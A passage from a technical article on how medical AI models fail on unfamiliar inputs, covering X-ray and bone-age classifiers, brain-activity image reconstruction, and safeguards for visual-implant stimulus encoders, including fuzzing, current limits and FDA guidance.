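new weights = 0.8 × developer's weights + 0.2 × hospital's weights

The best version compares a new image only with training images from the class that the original classifier predicted. Wagner and colleagues tested it on the tumour cells from OpenMIBOOD. It reached an AUROC of 98.3% on cells from unrelated medical tests, but averaged 69.0% on the seven sets with other tumour types, with a range of 59.6% to 79.3%. It scored 61.2% on the set that differed from the training data only in cell type, where five of the seven detectors in the comparison scored higher.

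The 69.0% average was the highest in that comparison, which did not include MDSEns. MDSEns had scored 91.8% on the same seven groups of tumour images in OpenMIBOOD, although with a different classifier and more help from foreign examples. The claim that DIsoN outperforms the best existing detectors therefore needs a test against MDSEns.

Wagner and colleagues also looked for objects unrelated to the diagnosis, namely pacemakers in chest X-rays, rulers in photographs of skin lesions and text on breast ultrasound images. DIsoN scored 83.9% for pacemakers, 88.0% for rulers and 66.6% for text, while MSP averaged 59.7%.

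A detector with an AUROC of 83.9% would still raise many false alarms. To catch 95% of the X-rays with pacemakers, it would also have to flag 60.5% of those without. (The paper calls this figure a false positive rate but doesn't say which images it counts. Its percentages for skin lesions match whole numbers of ordinary images, such as 57 out of 142, so a false positive must be an ordinary image that was flagged.) If 20 of a hospital's 1,000 X-rays showed a pacemaker, the detector would flag 19 of those and 593 others.

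Even a correctly flagged X-ray might not have led to a wrong diagnosis. The classifier in that test detected enlarged hearts, and it may still do so accurately when a pacemaker is visible. The researchers measured how well DIsoN detected the pacemakers, not how many wrong diagnoses the pacemakers caused.

### Knees, flowers and house numbers

Testing with unrelated images matters because hospitals sometimes mix up their files. *A knee cannot have lung disease* (Wollek, Willem and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patient who has several body parts X-rayed and one of the images gets the wrong label. If software uses the model's diagnosis to decide which patients a radiologist sees first, a knee X-ray confidently diagnosed with lung disease could make someone with a collapsed lung wait longer.

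Researchers trained a widely used type of chest X-ray classifier on 78,468 images. On 22,433 familiar test images, its average AUC was 83%, meaning that it scored an X-ray with a given finding higher than one without it 83% of the time. They then tested it on 3,860 images from each of three collections, which contained hands, arms and various other body parts but no chests.

The classifier accepted every foreign image because it had no way to reject one. This acceptance rate does not show how often it would have reported a disease, since it could also output "no finding". Wollek and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as a diagnosis of lung disease for every foreign image.

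Adding a detector gave more informative results. A detector that used the classifier's highest raw output had an average AUROC of 72.6%, while one that measured distance from the training images in a late layer reached 98.2%. The researchers also retrained the classifier to keep every output low on 3,088 added ImageNet photographs, then rejected any image for which no output was high. This method reached 91.3% on the X-rays of other body parts, even though the added photographs showed everyday things. When they replaced half of the photographs with non-chest X-rays, the score rose to 99.9%.

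In *Can AI distinguish a bone radiograph from photos of flowers or cars?*, Yi, Arun and colleagues (2021) tested a free, publicly available web application that estimates the maturity of a child's bones, or bone age, from an X-ray of the left hand. Its network had won a competition in 2017 with an average error of about four months. The researchers uploaded 50 hand X-rays and 350 other images, with 50 each of elbows, chests, faces, flowers, cars, houses and street numbers.

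The application returned an age for all 400 images without rejecting any, in about 1.1 seconds each. Yi and colleagues also checked whether its answers for other bones were roughly right. They were not:

| X-rays | Children's actual ages | Average age from the application |
|---|---|---|
| Elbows | 1 to 18 years, average 10.3 | 5.2 years |
| Chests | 1 to 5 years | 11.2 years |

For 49 of the 50 chest images, the application gave an age above five. Actual age only approximates bone age, but differences this large are hard to explain except as errors by the network. Like a stimulus encoder, this network is a regression model, so it gave no probability alongside the age that could have warned the user.

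The researchers did not test the version of the application that the company sells, which may check its input. But commercial products can make the same kind of mistake. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI comes up short in radiology qualifying exams* describes a product in clinical use at more than ten European hospitals that was tested on a mock radiologists' exam. It reported a collapsed lung on a normal X-ray of a child's abdomen, when it should have rejected the image. One example is not enough to tell how common such errors are.

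At least one bone-age product, BoneXpert, was designed to reject unsuitable images. *Accuracy and self-validation of automated bone age determination* describes how it gives an answer only when it can establish that the image is within its limits. The paper reports very few large errors and a rejection rate of at most 0.4%. Because the paper argues for the product's own design, an independent test with images of flowers and elbows would be more convincing.

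The same paper explains why an average error can hide a dangerous mistake. Suppose the error for one child in a 200-image test grew from four months to two years. The average error would rise by only 2.4%, but that child could get the wrong treatment.

### When the image is of the right kind

The competition-winning bone-age network also had trouble with altered hand X-rays. AuntMinnie's *Bone age prediction models may not perform as well in real world* reports that University of Maryland researchers first tested it on hand X-rays from another source, and it did well. When they rotated, flipped, brightened or inverted X-rays, changed their contrast or resolution, or added the usual marker for left or right, the network's answers became inconsistent, and more of its errors were large enough to matter clinically.

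These changes resemble a fuzzer's mutations and reflect differences in how hospitals process X-rays. They revealed errors that images from another source had not, so a developer needs both kinds of test. For example, a hospital might store its X-rays with black and white reversed, and a test set from elsewhere would not reveal the resulting errors unless it included reversed images.

*Detecting Spurious Correlations With Sanity Tests for Artificial Intelligence Guided Radiology Systems* mentions a system that learned to detect pneumonia in X-rays from several institutions but failed to generalise to new hospitals. Such a system may rely on a feature that merely accompanied the disease in its training data. For instance, if most of the pneumonia patients in that data came from one hospital, the system could learn to associate pneumonia with a mark that the hospital's scanner left on every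 image, which would mislead it at other hospitals.

Leaving rejected images out of the accuracy figure can also make a model look better than it is. If software rejects 10% of images and gets 95% of the rest right, it gives a correct answer for only 85.5% of all images. *Lessons learned from independent external validation of an AI tool*, about a breast-screening tool in the UK, therefore asks future studies to report which images the software rejected. It also suggests testing with poor-quality images that a person would reject.

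### Pictures invented from brain activity

Some models generate a whole picture, and when the input is unfamiliar, the picture can look convincing but be mostly made up. Researchers have used such models to reconstruct what a person is looking at from functional MRI (fMRI), which measures brain activity through changes in blood flow. This might one day help people who cannot communicate. The training data pairs brain scans with the photographs that volunteers saw in the scanner.

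*Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) compared two of these methods with an older one, iCNN. The two newer methods first translate the brain scan into a list of numbers that describes the picture, including its meaning. An image generator that normally turns text into pictures then draws a picture from that description. iCNN instead adjusts an image until its visual features match those predicted from the brain scan.

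All three methods worked well on the dataset used to develop the two newer ones. Each volunteer contributed about 30,000 brain scans, but the photographs fell into only about 40 groups, such as airplanes, giraffes and tennis. The same groups appeared in the training and test sets, and many test photographs closely resembled ones in the training set.

Shirakawa and colleagues then used a second dataset, whose designers had kept the test categories out of the training data. The two newer methods still produced realistic pictures, but often of the wrong thing. Even when the volunteer had looked at a simple geometric shape, these methods produced a realistic scene. The older method's pictures were fairly close to the originals on both datasets.

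The researchers traced much of the problem to the translation step. In one test, they removed an entire group, such as skiing, from the training data and checked which of the 40 groups the translated description of a skiing scan most resembled. For many groups, the translation was right 0% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing, because it moved the description to a group that was still in the training data.

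Part of the reason is mathematical. The translation uses ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps its weights small. If the rows of a matrix *X* are the training scans and the rows of *Y* are the matching descriptions, the predicted description for a new scan *x* is

*ŷ* = *Y*<sup>T</sup>*m*, where *m* = *X*(*X*<sup>T</sup>*X* + *λI*)<sup>−1</sup>*x*

Here *λ* controls how strongly the method favours small weights, and *I* is the identity matrix. The vector *m* contains one number per training scan, so the prediction is always a weighted sum of the training descriptions:

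*ŷ* = *m*<sub>1</sub>*y*<sub>1</sub> + *m*<sub>2</sub>*y*<sub>2</sub> + … + *m*<sub>*N*</sub>*y*<sub>*N*</sub>

Suppose each photograph is described by three numbers, and the third is zero for every training photograph. The model will then predict zero for the third number, whatever the brain scan contains. Real descriptions are far longer, but training on photographs from only 40 groups still leaves many combinations of numbers that the model cannot predict. Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse. In their simulations, training the model on more groups allowed it to predict new ones.

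Variety in the training data can matter more than the number of examples. An earlier decoder learned from only 400 random 10 × 10 grids of black and white squares. It predicted the contrast at each location separately and combined the results, so it could reconstruct crosses and letters that were not in its training data.

### How a random signal can pass a test

In one experiment, Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled the brain data so that it no longer contained any information about the photographs. From the shuffled data, they generated five pictures for each photograph and kept the one that looked most like it, following a procedure from one of the original studies. Some of the pictures they kept were still convincing.

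A simple calculation shows how selection can do this. Suppose that each picture shows one of 40 subjects at random. The chance that at least one of five pictures has the right subject is

1 − (39/40)<sup>5</sup> ≈ 12%

For 1,000 photographs, that would give about 120 pictures with the right subject, more than enough for a figure in a paper. This is only a rough illustration, because the real pictures are not independent random draws. The other original study did not select its pictures this way.

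Pairwise tests, a common way of scoring the results, can also hide the problem. They check whether a prediction is closer to the right image than to one other image. The translated descriptions often did better than chance on this test even when their group was missing from the training data and they never matched the right group. For example, a description of a skiing photograph may pass because it is closer to skiing than to a plate of food, even though it is closest to surfing.

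A harder test is to make the program pick the right image from many candidates. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) gives the example of a test with 100 candidates, where a genuine reconstruction identifies the right image about 90% of the time and an invented one about 1% of the time. A correct identification is therefore about 90 times as likely with a genuine reconstruction as with an invented one. With only two candidates, it is at most twice as likely, because an invented reconstruction is right half the time by chance.

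Shirakawa and colleagues ran an even harder version of the test, which required picking the right photograph out from among 8,859 training photographs. Using the descriptions that the newer methods rely on, this succeeded almost 0% of the time, even though the photograph came from a familiar group. Features from the older method did moderately well.

The researchers also tested the image generators separately by giving them the true description of each photograph, as if the translation from brain activity had been perfect. The newer methods produced pictures that were similar to the photographs in meaning but different in appearance. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026) points out that the generator then limits the whole system, and improving the translation cannot fix this.

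These tests covered two reconstruction methods, so they do not show that every newer method has the same faults. But the shuffled-data test takes little effort, and a developer can run it on almost any model that turns a measurement into a picture. If the pictures look about as realistic without the signal, their realism is not evidence that the model used it.

### How the failures differ

Output limits cannot catch every failure, as the bone age application shows. Its average answer for the elbows, 5.2 years, is a normal bone age for a child, so a program that checked for ages below zero or above 20 would accept it. By contrast, a simple limit check can catch an encoder that outputs 7 mA when the limit is 6 mA, as in the tests by Downing and colleagues, even if no one knows the right stimulus.

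When a model gives a wrong label or measurement, a person can still catch the error. Someone who opens the X-ray will see a knee and ignore the diagnosis. This check is lost when software sorts the patients before anyone looks at the images. It is also less reliable for a disease the model has never seen, because the image is still of the expected kind. The detectors help little in that case too, because they perform worst when only the disease is new.

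A sharp, detailed picture that the model has invented is harder to question than a blurred reconstruction, which looks uncertain. A sharp picture of a dog looks like evidence that the person saw a dog. In an experiment, researchers can compare the picture with the photograph the person was viewing. If the person is only imagining something, there is no photograph to compare it with, and the detail may have come entirely from the generator.

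The main difficulty in using DIsoN with a stimulus encoder is its speed. It takes between 40 seconds and 4 minutes per image, which may be acceptable for an X-ray that a radiologist will not read for an hour. An implant that processes 20 frames a second would deliver at least 800 stimuli before the first result arrived. The implant's safeguards have to work within a single frame, which favours simple checks on the output.

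Those checks would miss an encoder that responded to a staircase with moderate currents that the user would perceive as a flat floor. To find such a failure, a tester would have to run the pulses through a simulated patient and check whether the edges of the steps still appear in the simulated percept.

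## Using the failures to improve or guard the device

A fuzzing run produces a list of images and the limits they broke. For each failure, the developer has to decide whether to change the encoder, put a safeguard between the encoder and the electrodes, or accept the failure and record why. For example, a retinal encoder might specify a total of 7 mA for a photograph of a sunlit room when the limit is 6 mA. The developer first runs the saved image again with the same weights and patient parameters to confirm the result. Dimming, blurring or cropping the image one step at a time may then show what raises the current.

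Some failures are easy to fix. The cortical encoders that Downing and colleagues tested had a maximum charge of 21.76 nC, above the 20.4 nC limit. A developer could multiply every amplitude by 20.4/21.76, or 0.9375, so that no image could cause a charge violation. The phosphenes would be slightly dimmer. The same change would bring any total current up to 3.84 mA within the 3.6 mA limit, since 3.84 × 0.9375 = 3.6, but it would not reduce the number of active electrodes when there are too many.

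The 7 mA pattern is harder to fix because the original retinal encoder has no maximum output to lower.

### Retraining on the failing images

To retrain a classifier, the developer adds the failing image to the training data with its correct label. An encoder needs no label, but its usual training objective doesn't include electrical current. Retraining on the sunlit room may therefore make the percept more accurate while the encoder still uses 7 mA or more. When the failure is excessive current, new images help only if the developer also penalizes or caps the current, or dims the target so that a faithful percept needs less current.

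Downing and colleagues did not retrain any encoder on the failures they found. They suggest that developers use the failures to revise the design or training by hand, and leave automatic use of failures during training to future work. The evidence that retraining on fuzzed images helps comes from classifiers, where the benefit varied greatly with the fuzzer's selection rule. Berend and colleagues got better results when they took the training distribution into account.

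To retest the encoder, the developer has to keep some failures out of the new training data. If 1,000 violations descend from 20 seeds and the developer splits them at random, nearly every withheld image will come from the same seed as images in the training data, so the encoder might pass only because it has learned those 20 scenes. It is better to withhold every descendant of, say, five seeds. The developer should also fuzz the retrained encoder from new seeds, in case retraining has created failures elsewhere.

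### Penalising unsafe pulses

In *End-to-end learning of safe stimulation parameters for cortical neuroprosthetic vision*, Küçükoğlu, Rueckauer and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder to choose stimulation amplitude, pulse width and frequency within safety limits. They tested it in simulation on naturalistic navigation videos. Keeping stimulation at safe levels did not reduce the quality of the images reconstructed from the phosphenes, and it consistently made the phosphene vision more meaningful.

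Downing and colleagues describe this work as penalising unsafe stimuli during training. They object that such methods can lower the average output without checking that the trained encoder stays within its limits on new images. They did not fuzz this encoder, so their results don't show how well it would do.

A small calculation shows why a penalty may leave some violations even on the training images. Suppose training minimises

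picture error + *λ* × max(0, *I* − 6)²

where *I* is the total current in milliamps and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Within the limit, the penalty is zero. Just above it, suppose each extra milliamp would lower the picture error by *g*. The best trade-off is then an excess of *g*/(2*λ*). With *g* = 0.02 and *λ* = 0.1, the encoder settles at 6.1 mA. Doubling *λ* halves the excess but never removes it.

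A penalty proportional to the excess, rather than to its square, can remove the excess completely if *λ* is larger than *g*. However, *g* differs between images, and the gain in picture quality may be much larger for a bright photograph than for any digit in the training data.

The limit on active electrodes is also hard to use in training, because a count changes in steps and gives the training program no slope to follow. A developer might replace the count with a smooth version, such as the sum of *a*/(*a* + 5) over all electrodes, where *a* is the amplitude in microamps. An electrode at 50 µA then counts as 0.91 and one at 5 µA as 0.5. But 150 electrodes at 5 µA would count as only 75, so a penalty that starts at 100 would not apply to them. The retest therefore has to use the original limits rather than the smooth substitutes, and report the results for each limit separately.

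### Clipping and rescaling

The device can also correct a pattern after the encoder has produced it. Suppose the 7 mA pattern consists of 60 electrodes at 90 µA and 40 at 40 µA, and the user needs at least 36 µA on an electrode to see its phosphene. To bring the total down to 6 mA, the firmware multiplies every amplitude by 6/7. The strong electrodes drop to 77 µA and their phosphenes stay visible. The weak ones drop to 34 µA, which is too low to see, although the device still sends about 1.4 mA through them in total. The user loses all 40 of those phosphenes, which may have shown whatever was in the shaded half of the room.

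Any electrode less than one sixth above its threshold disappears in this way. Other corrections give different pictures:

| Correction | 60 strong electrodes | 40 weak electrodes | Total | Visible phosphenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything by 6/7 | 77.1 µA | 34.3 µA | 6.0 mA | 60 |
| Cap each electrode at 73.3 µA | 73.3 µA | 40 µA | 6.0 mA | 100 |
| Switch off the weak electrodes | 90 µA | 0 | 5.4 mA | 60 |
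| Drop the whole pattern | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cap keeps every spot but reduces the contrast, since the strong electrodes now carry 1.83 times as much current as the weak ones, down from 2.25 times. The actual losses would be less regular than those in the table because real thresholds differ between electrodes and depend on pulse duration and frequency, and two neighbouring electrodes may together produce a spot that neither would produce alone.

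Rescaling can also make the picture flicker. If the encoder keeps the weak electrodes at 40 µA while the strong ones vary with the light, rescaling lowers the weak ones below 36 µA whenever the encoder's total exceeds 6.7 mA. If a user's slight head movements made the total keep crossing 6.7 mA, the user would see 40 spots blink on and off.

Developers can build the correction into the encoder as a final layer:

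new *a*<sub>*i*</sub> = *a*<sub>*i*</sub> × min(1, 6 mA / total current)

The total then can't exceed 6 mA for any image, whether or not it resembles the training data. If the layer is present during training and the simulated patient has realistic thresholds, the encoder can also learn patterns that still work after rescaling.

A retest still makes sense because the guarantee applies to the formula, and the device may not follow it exactly. For example, a stimulator that accepts only whole microamps and always rounds up could add almost 0.1 mA over 100 electrodes. Rounding down avoids this. The tester should check that the final values are within the limits, and run each pattern through the simulated patient with and without the correction to see what it removed.

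### What a hardware limiter hides

A limiter in the hardware or firmware is worth having alongside any other measures, because it can block an excessive stimulus whatever the cause. But with a limiter in place, a tester who measures only the current at the electrodes cannot tell a good encoder from a bad one. Suppose encoder A exceeds a 6 mA limit on one frame in 10,000 and encoder B on one frame in ten. The limiter keeps the current from exceeding 6 mA with either encoder, so both pass. At 20 frames a second, however, the limiter would alter an average of two frames every second for someone using encoder B.

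Encoder B also relies on the limiter far more than A does. If the limiter missed one excessive pattern in a million, at random, it would let one through about every 139 hours with B, which produces 7,200 excessive patterns an hour. For someone who wears the device 12 hours a day, that is about once every 12 days, compared with about once every 32 years for A. Software faults are rarely random, though. A limiter with a bug might miss the same kind of pattern every time, and an encoder that often produces that pattern would repeatedly expose the user to it.

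Downing and colleagues add that relying on such safeguards keeps developers from refining the encoder step by step. Developers can address this simply by recording each pattern before and after the limiter changes it. Each correction then gives them a failing test they did not have to search for. Saving the camera image as well would make the failure easier to reproduce, but it would mean storing pictures of the user's home and family, so the user has to agree to it.

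### Computing each stimulus within bounds

Another option is to do without a learned encoder. Konermann, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculate the stimulus for each image from a model of the patient in *Training-Free Stimulus Encoding for Retinal Implants via Sparse Projected Gradient Descent*. They do this partly because learned encoders may generalise poorly to arbitrary images, for which they cite the preprint of *Fuzzing the brain*.

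They first activate each simulated electrode alone and record the percept. These percepts form the columns of a matrix *P*, so *Ps* predicts what the patient would see for a list of amplitudes *s*, each between 0 and 1. For a target image *x*, the program looks for the amplitudes that minimise the squared difference between *Ps* and *x* by repeating one step:

new *s* = clip( *s* − *α P*<sup>T</sup>(*Ps* − *x*) )

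The program compares the predicted percept with the target, adjusts the amplitudes in the direction that reduces the difference fastest, and clips them to the range 0 to 1. It recalculates the step size *α* each time.

Clipping inside the loop gives a better result than clipping once at the end. For example, two electrodes may have overlapping phosphenes, so that at full amplitude each produces a brightness of 1 at its own spot and 0.8 at the other's. The target is 1 at the first spot and 0.5 at the second. Without bounds, the exact solution is amplitudes of 1.67 and −0.83, which would need one phosphene to subtract light. Clipping this solution gives amplitudes of 1 and 0, which make the second spot's brightness 0.8 instead of 0.5. The loop can also pass through 1 and 0, but its next steps lower the first amplitude to 0.93, then 0.89, and eventually 0.85, which reduces the total squared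 error from 0.090 to 0.055.

In the researchers' simulations, the difference was often large. For one patient with large phosphenes, the average pixel error, on a scale where white is 1, was 195 when the unbounded solution was corrected afterwards and 0.14 with the loop.

But these bounds apply to each electrode separately. The published method doesn't limit charge, total current or the number of active electrodes, so it could still produce the 7 mA pattern. If the phase duration is fixed, the developer can convert the charge limit to a maximum amplitude and use that as the top of the scale.

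A limit on total current needs a different correction inside the loop. The standard correction subtracts the same amount from every amplitude, stopping at zero, until the total is within the limit. In the example with 60 strong and 40 weak electrodes, it would subtract 10 µA from each and leave the weak ones at 30 µA. Later steps would readjust the amplitudes to improve the picture, but a linear model has no threshold of perception, so it predicts a dimmer spot at 30 µA where the user would see none. The limit on active electrodes is harder still to enforce, because the program would have to choose which 100 of the 225 to keep.

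Calculating every stimulus also takes time. On Konermann and colleagues' graphics card, one step for 225 electrodes took 0.44 ms, so a device that processes 20 frames a second could run about 113 steps per frame. The researchers measured picture quality after 10,000 steps, which would take over four seconds. The method needed about 7 ms to match a good conventional way of shrinking the image, but 147 ms for an implant with 10,000 electrodes. Starting from the previous frame's solution might save time. The researchers have not yet validated the method on a small wearable processor, and they did not compare its pictures with a learned encoder's.

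Because the program clips the amplitudes at every step, a timer can stop it at any point and they will still be within their bounds. The method has no training data, so no image is out-of-distribution for it. But it depends on the patient model, and overestimating the size or elongation of the phosphenes harmed the picture more than underestimating either. To retest such an encoder, a tester should vary the patient parameters as well as the images, interrupt the calculation at random moments, and check all the device's limits.

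### Rejecting the image

The device can also discard the encoder's output and switch to a safe mode. For an X-ray classifier, the safe mode may just be a message that asks a radiologist to read the image. A visual implant has to keep showing something. If it repeats the last acceptable pattern, the user could be walking at 1.4 metres a second while the picture is frozen. If it stops stimulating, the user may not know whether the device has failed or the room is dark, so it would need to give an audible warning.

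A conventional encoder that copies image brightness could take over instead. With at most 60 µA on each electrode and at most 100 electrodes active, the total current could not exceed 6 mA. The picture would be worse, and electrodes with thresholds above 60 µA would produce no phosphenes, but the remaining phosphenes would still correspond to the camera image.

For an excessive current, a check on the encoder's output is a more reliable trigger for the safe mode than a detector for unfamiliar images, since the detector may miss the image that causes the violation and reject many harmless ones. Even if the detector wrongly rejects only 1% of frames at 20 frames a second, and each rejection starts a safe mode that lasts one second, the user could spend up to 12 minutes of every hour in it. A retest therefore needs hours of ordinary footage as well as the failing images. It should also include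 the moment when the device switches modes, since a faulty device might deliver one last bad pattern then.

For the photograph of the sunlit room, a developer might reasonably start with the rescaling layer, because it prevents excessive total current for every image. Retraining with bright photographs and a penalty could then make the layer act less often. The hardware limiter stays in place, with a record of every correction.

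### What regulators ask for

In the United States, the most relevant document is the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which the FDA still listed as a draft in July 2026. The final version is on the B-list of one of the FDA's publication agendas, which means the agency will publish it if resources permit.

In the draft, the FDA recommends that manufacturers validate a model on independent data and, depending on the risk, assess its robustness to "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data" and conditions of use. A manufacturer can clearly foresee that a camera worn on the head will capture streets and kitchens, so photographs of them are easier to justify as test inputs than random noise.

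The FDA also recommends describing how the device guards against bad inputs and outputs, including its loss functions, any quality checks on the input, and any processing of the output. For a visual implant, the description would cover a penalty on unsafe pulses, a detector for unfamiliar images, and a rescaling layer.

The FDA's draft also recommends that manufacturers report any differences between the version of the model they tested and the version they release, partly to make sure that nobody has adjusted the model to suit the test data. A developer who retrains an encoder on images from fuzzing failures has made them development data, and needs new images for the final validation.

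A manufacturer may also discover a failure after the device goes on sale. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final guidance on planning changes to a device in advance. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that once the FDA authorises a plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new submission for each one. Retraining on new failures might qualify if the plan describes it, but some modifications still require a new submission.

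The FDA's final guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (February 2026) lists fuzz testing under vulnerability testing, together with misuse and malformed or unexpected inputs. The purpose is to find security weaknesses, and the section on testing does not mention the outputs of AI models. A manufacturer could follow the guidance by sending corrupted camera frames to the processing unit and checking that the software does not crash. An intact photograph that leads to a current of 7 mA would not count as a failure in such a test unless the manufacturer had also included the current limit in its checks.

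Some of the FDA's advice would also suit model testing. The agency recommends naming the testing tools, their versions and their settings, and explaining any decision to postpone or leave out a fix. It also notes that a defect too unlikely to matter in ordinary software testing may need fixing if someone could exploit it. A rare encoder failure may likewise need fixing if an attacker could feed the triggering image into the device.

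The recommendations in these three FDA documents are not binding, so none of the documents requires out-of-distribution seeds. The European Union's AI Act is binding, and its Article 15, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Article 15 does not require out-of-distribution seeds either, or prescribe how to choose test images.

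A manufacturer can still submit such tests as evidence of robustness. In its draft on AI-enabled devices, the FDA encourages manufacturers to discuss novel validation methods with it early. That discussion would be a good time to agree on the seeds, mutations and limits.
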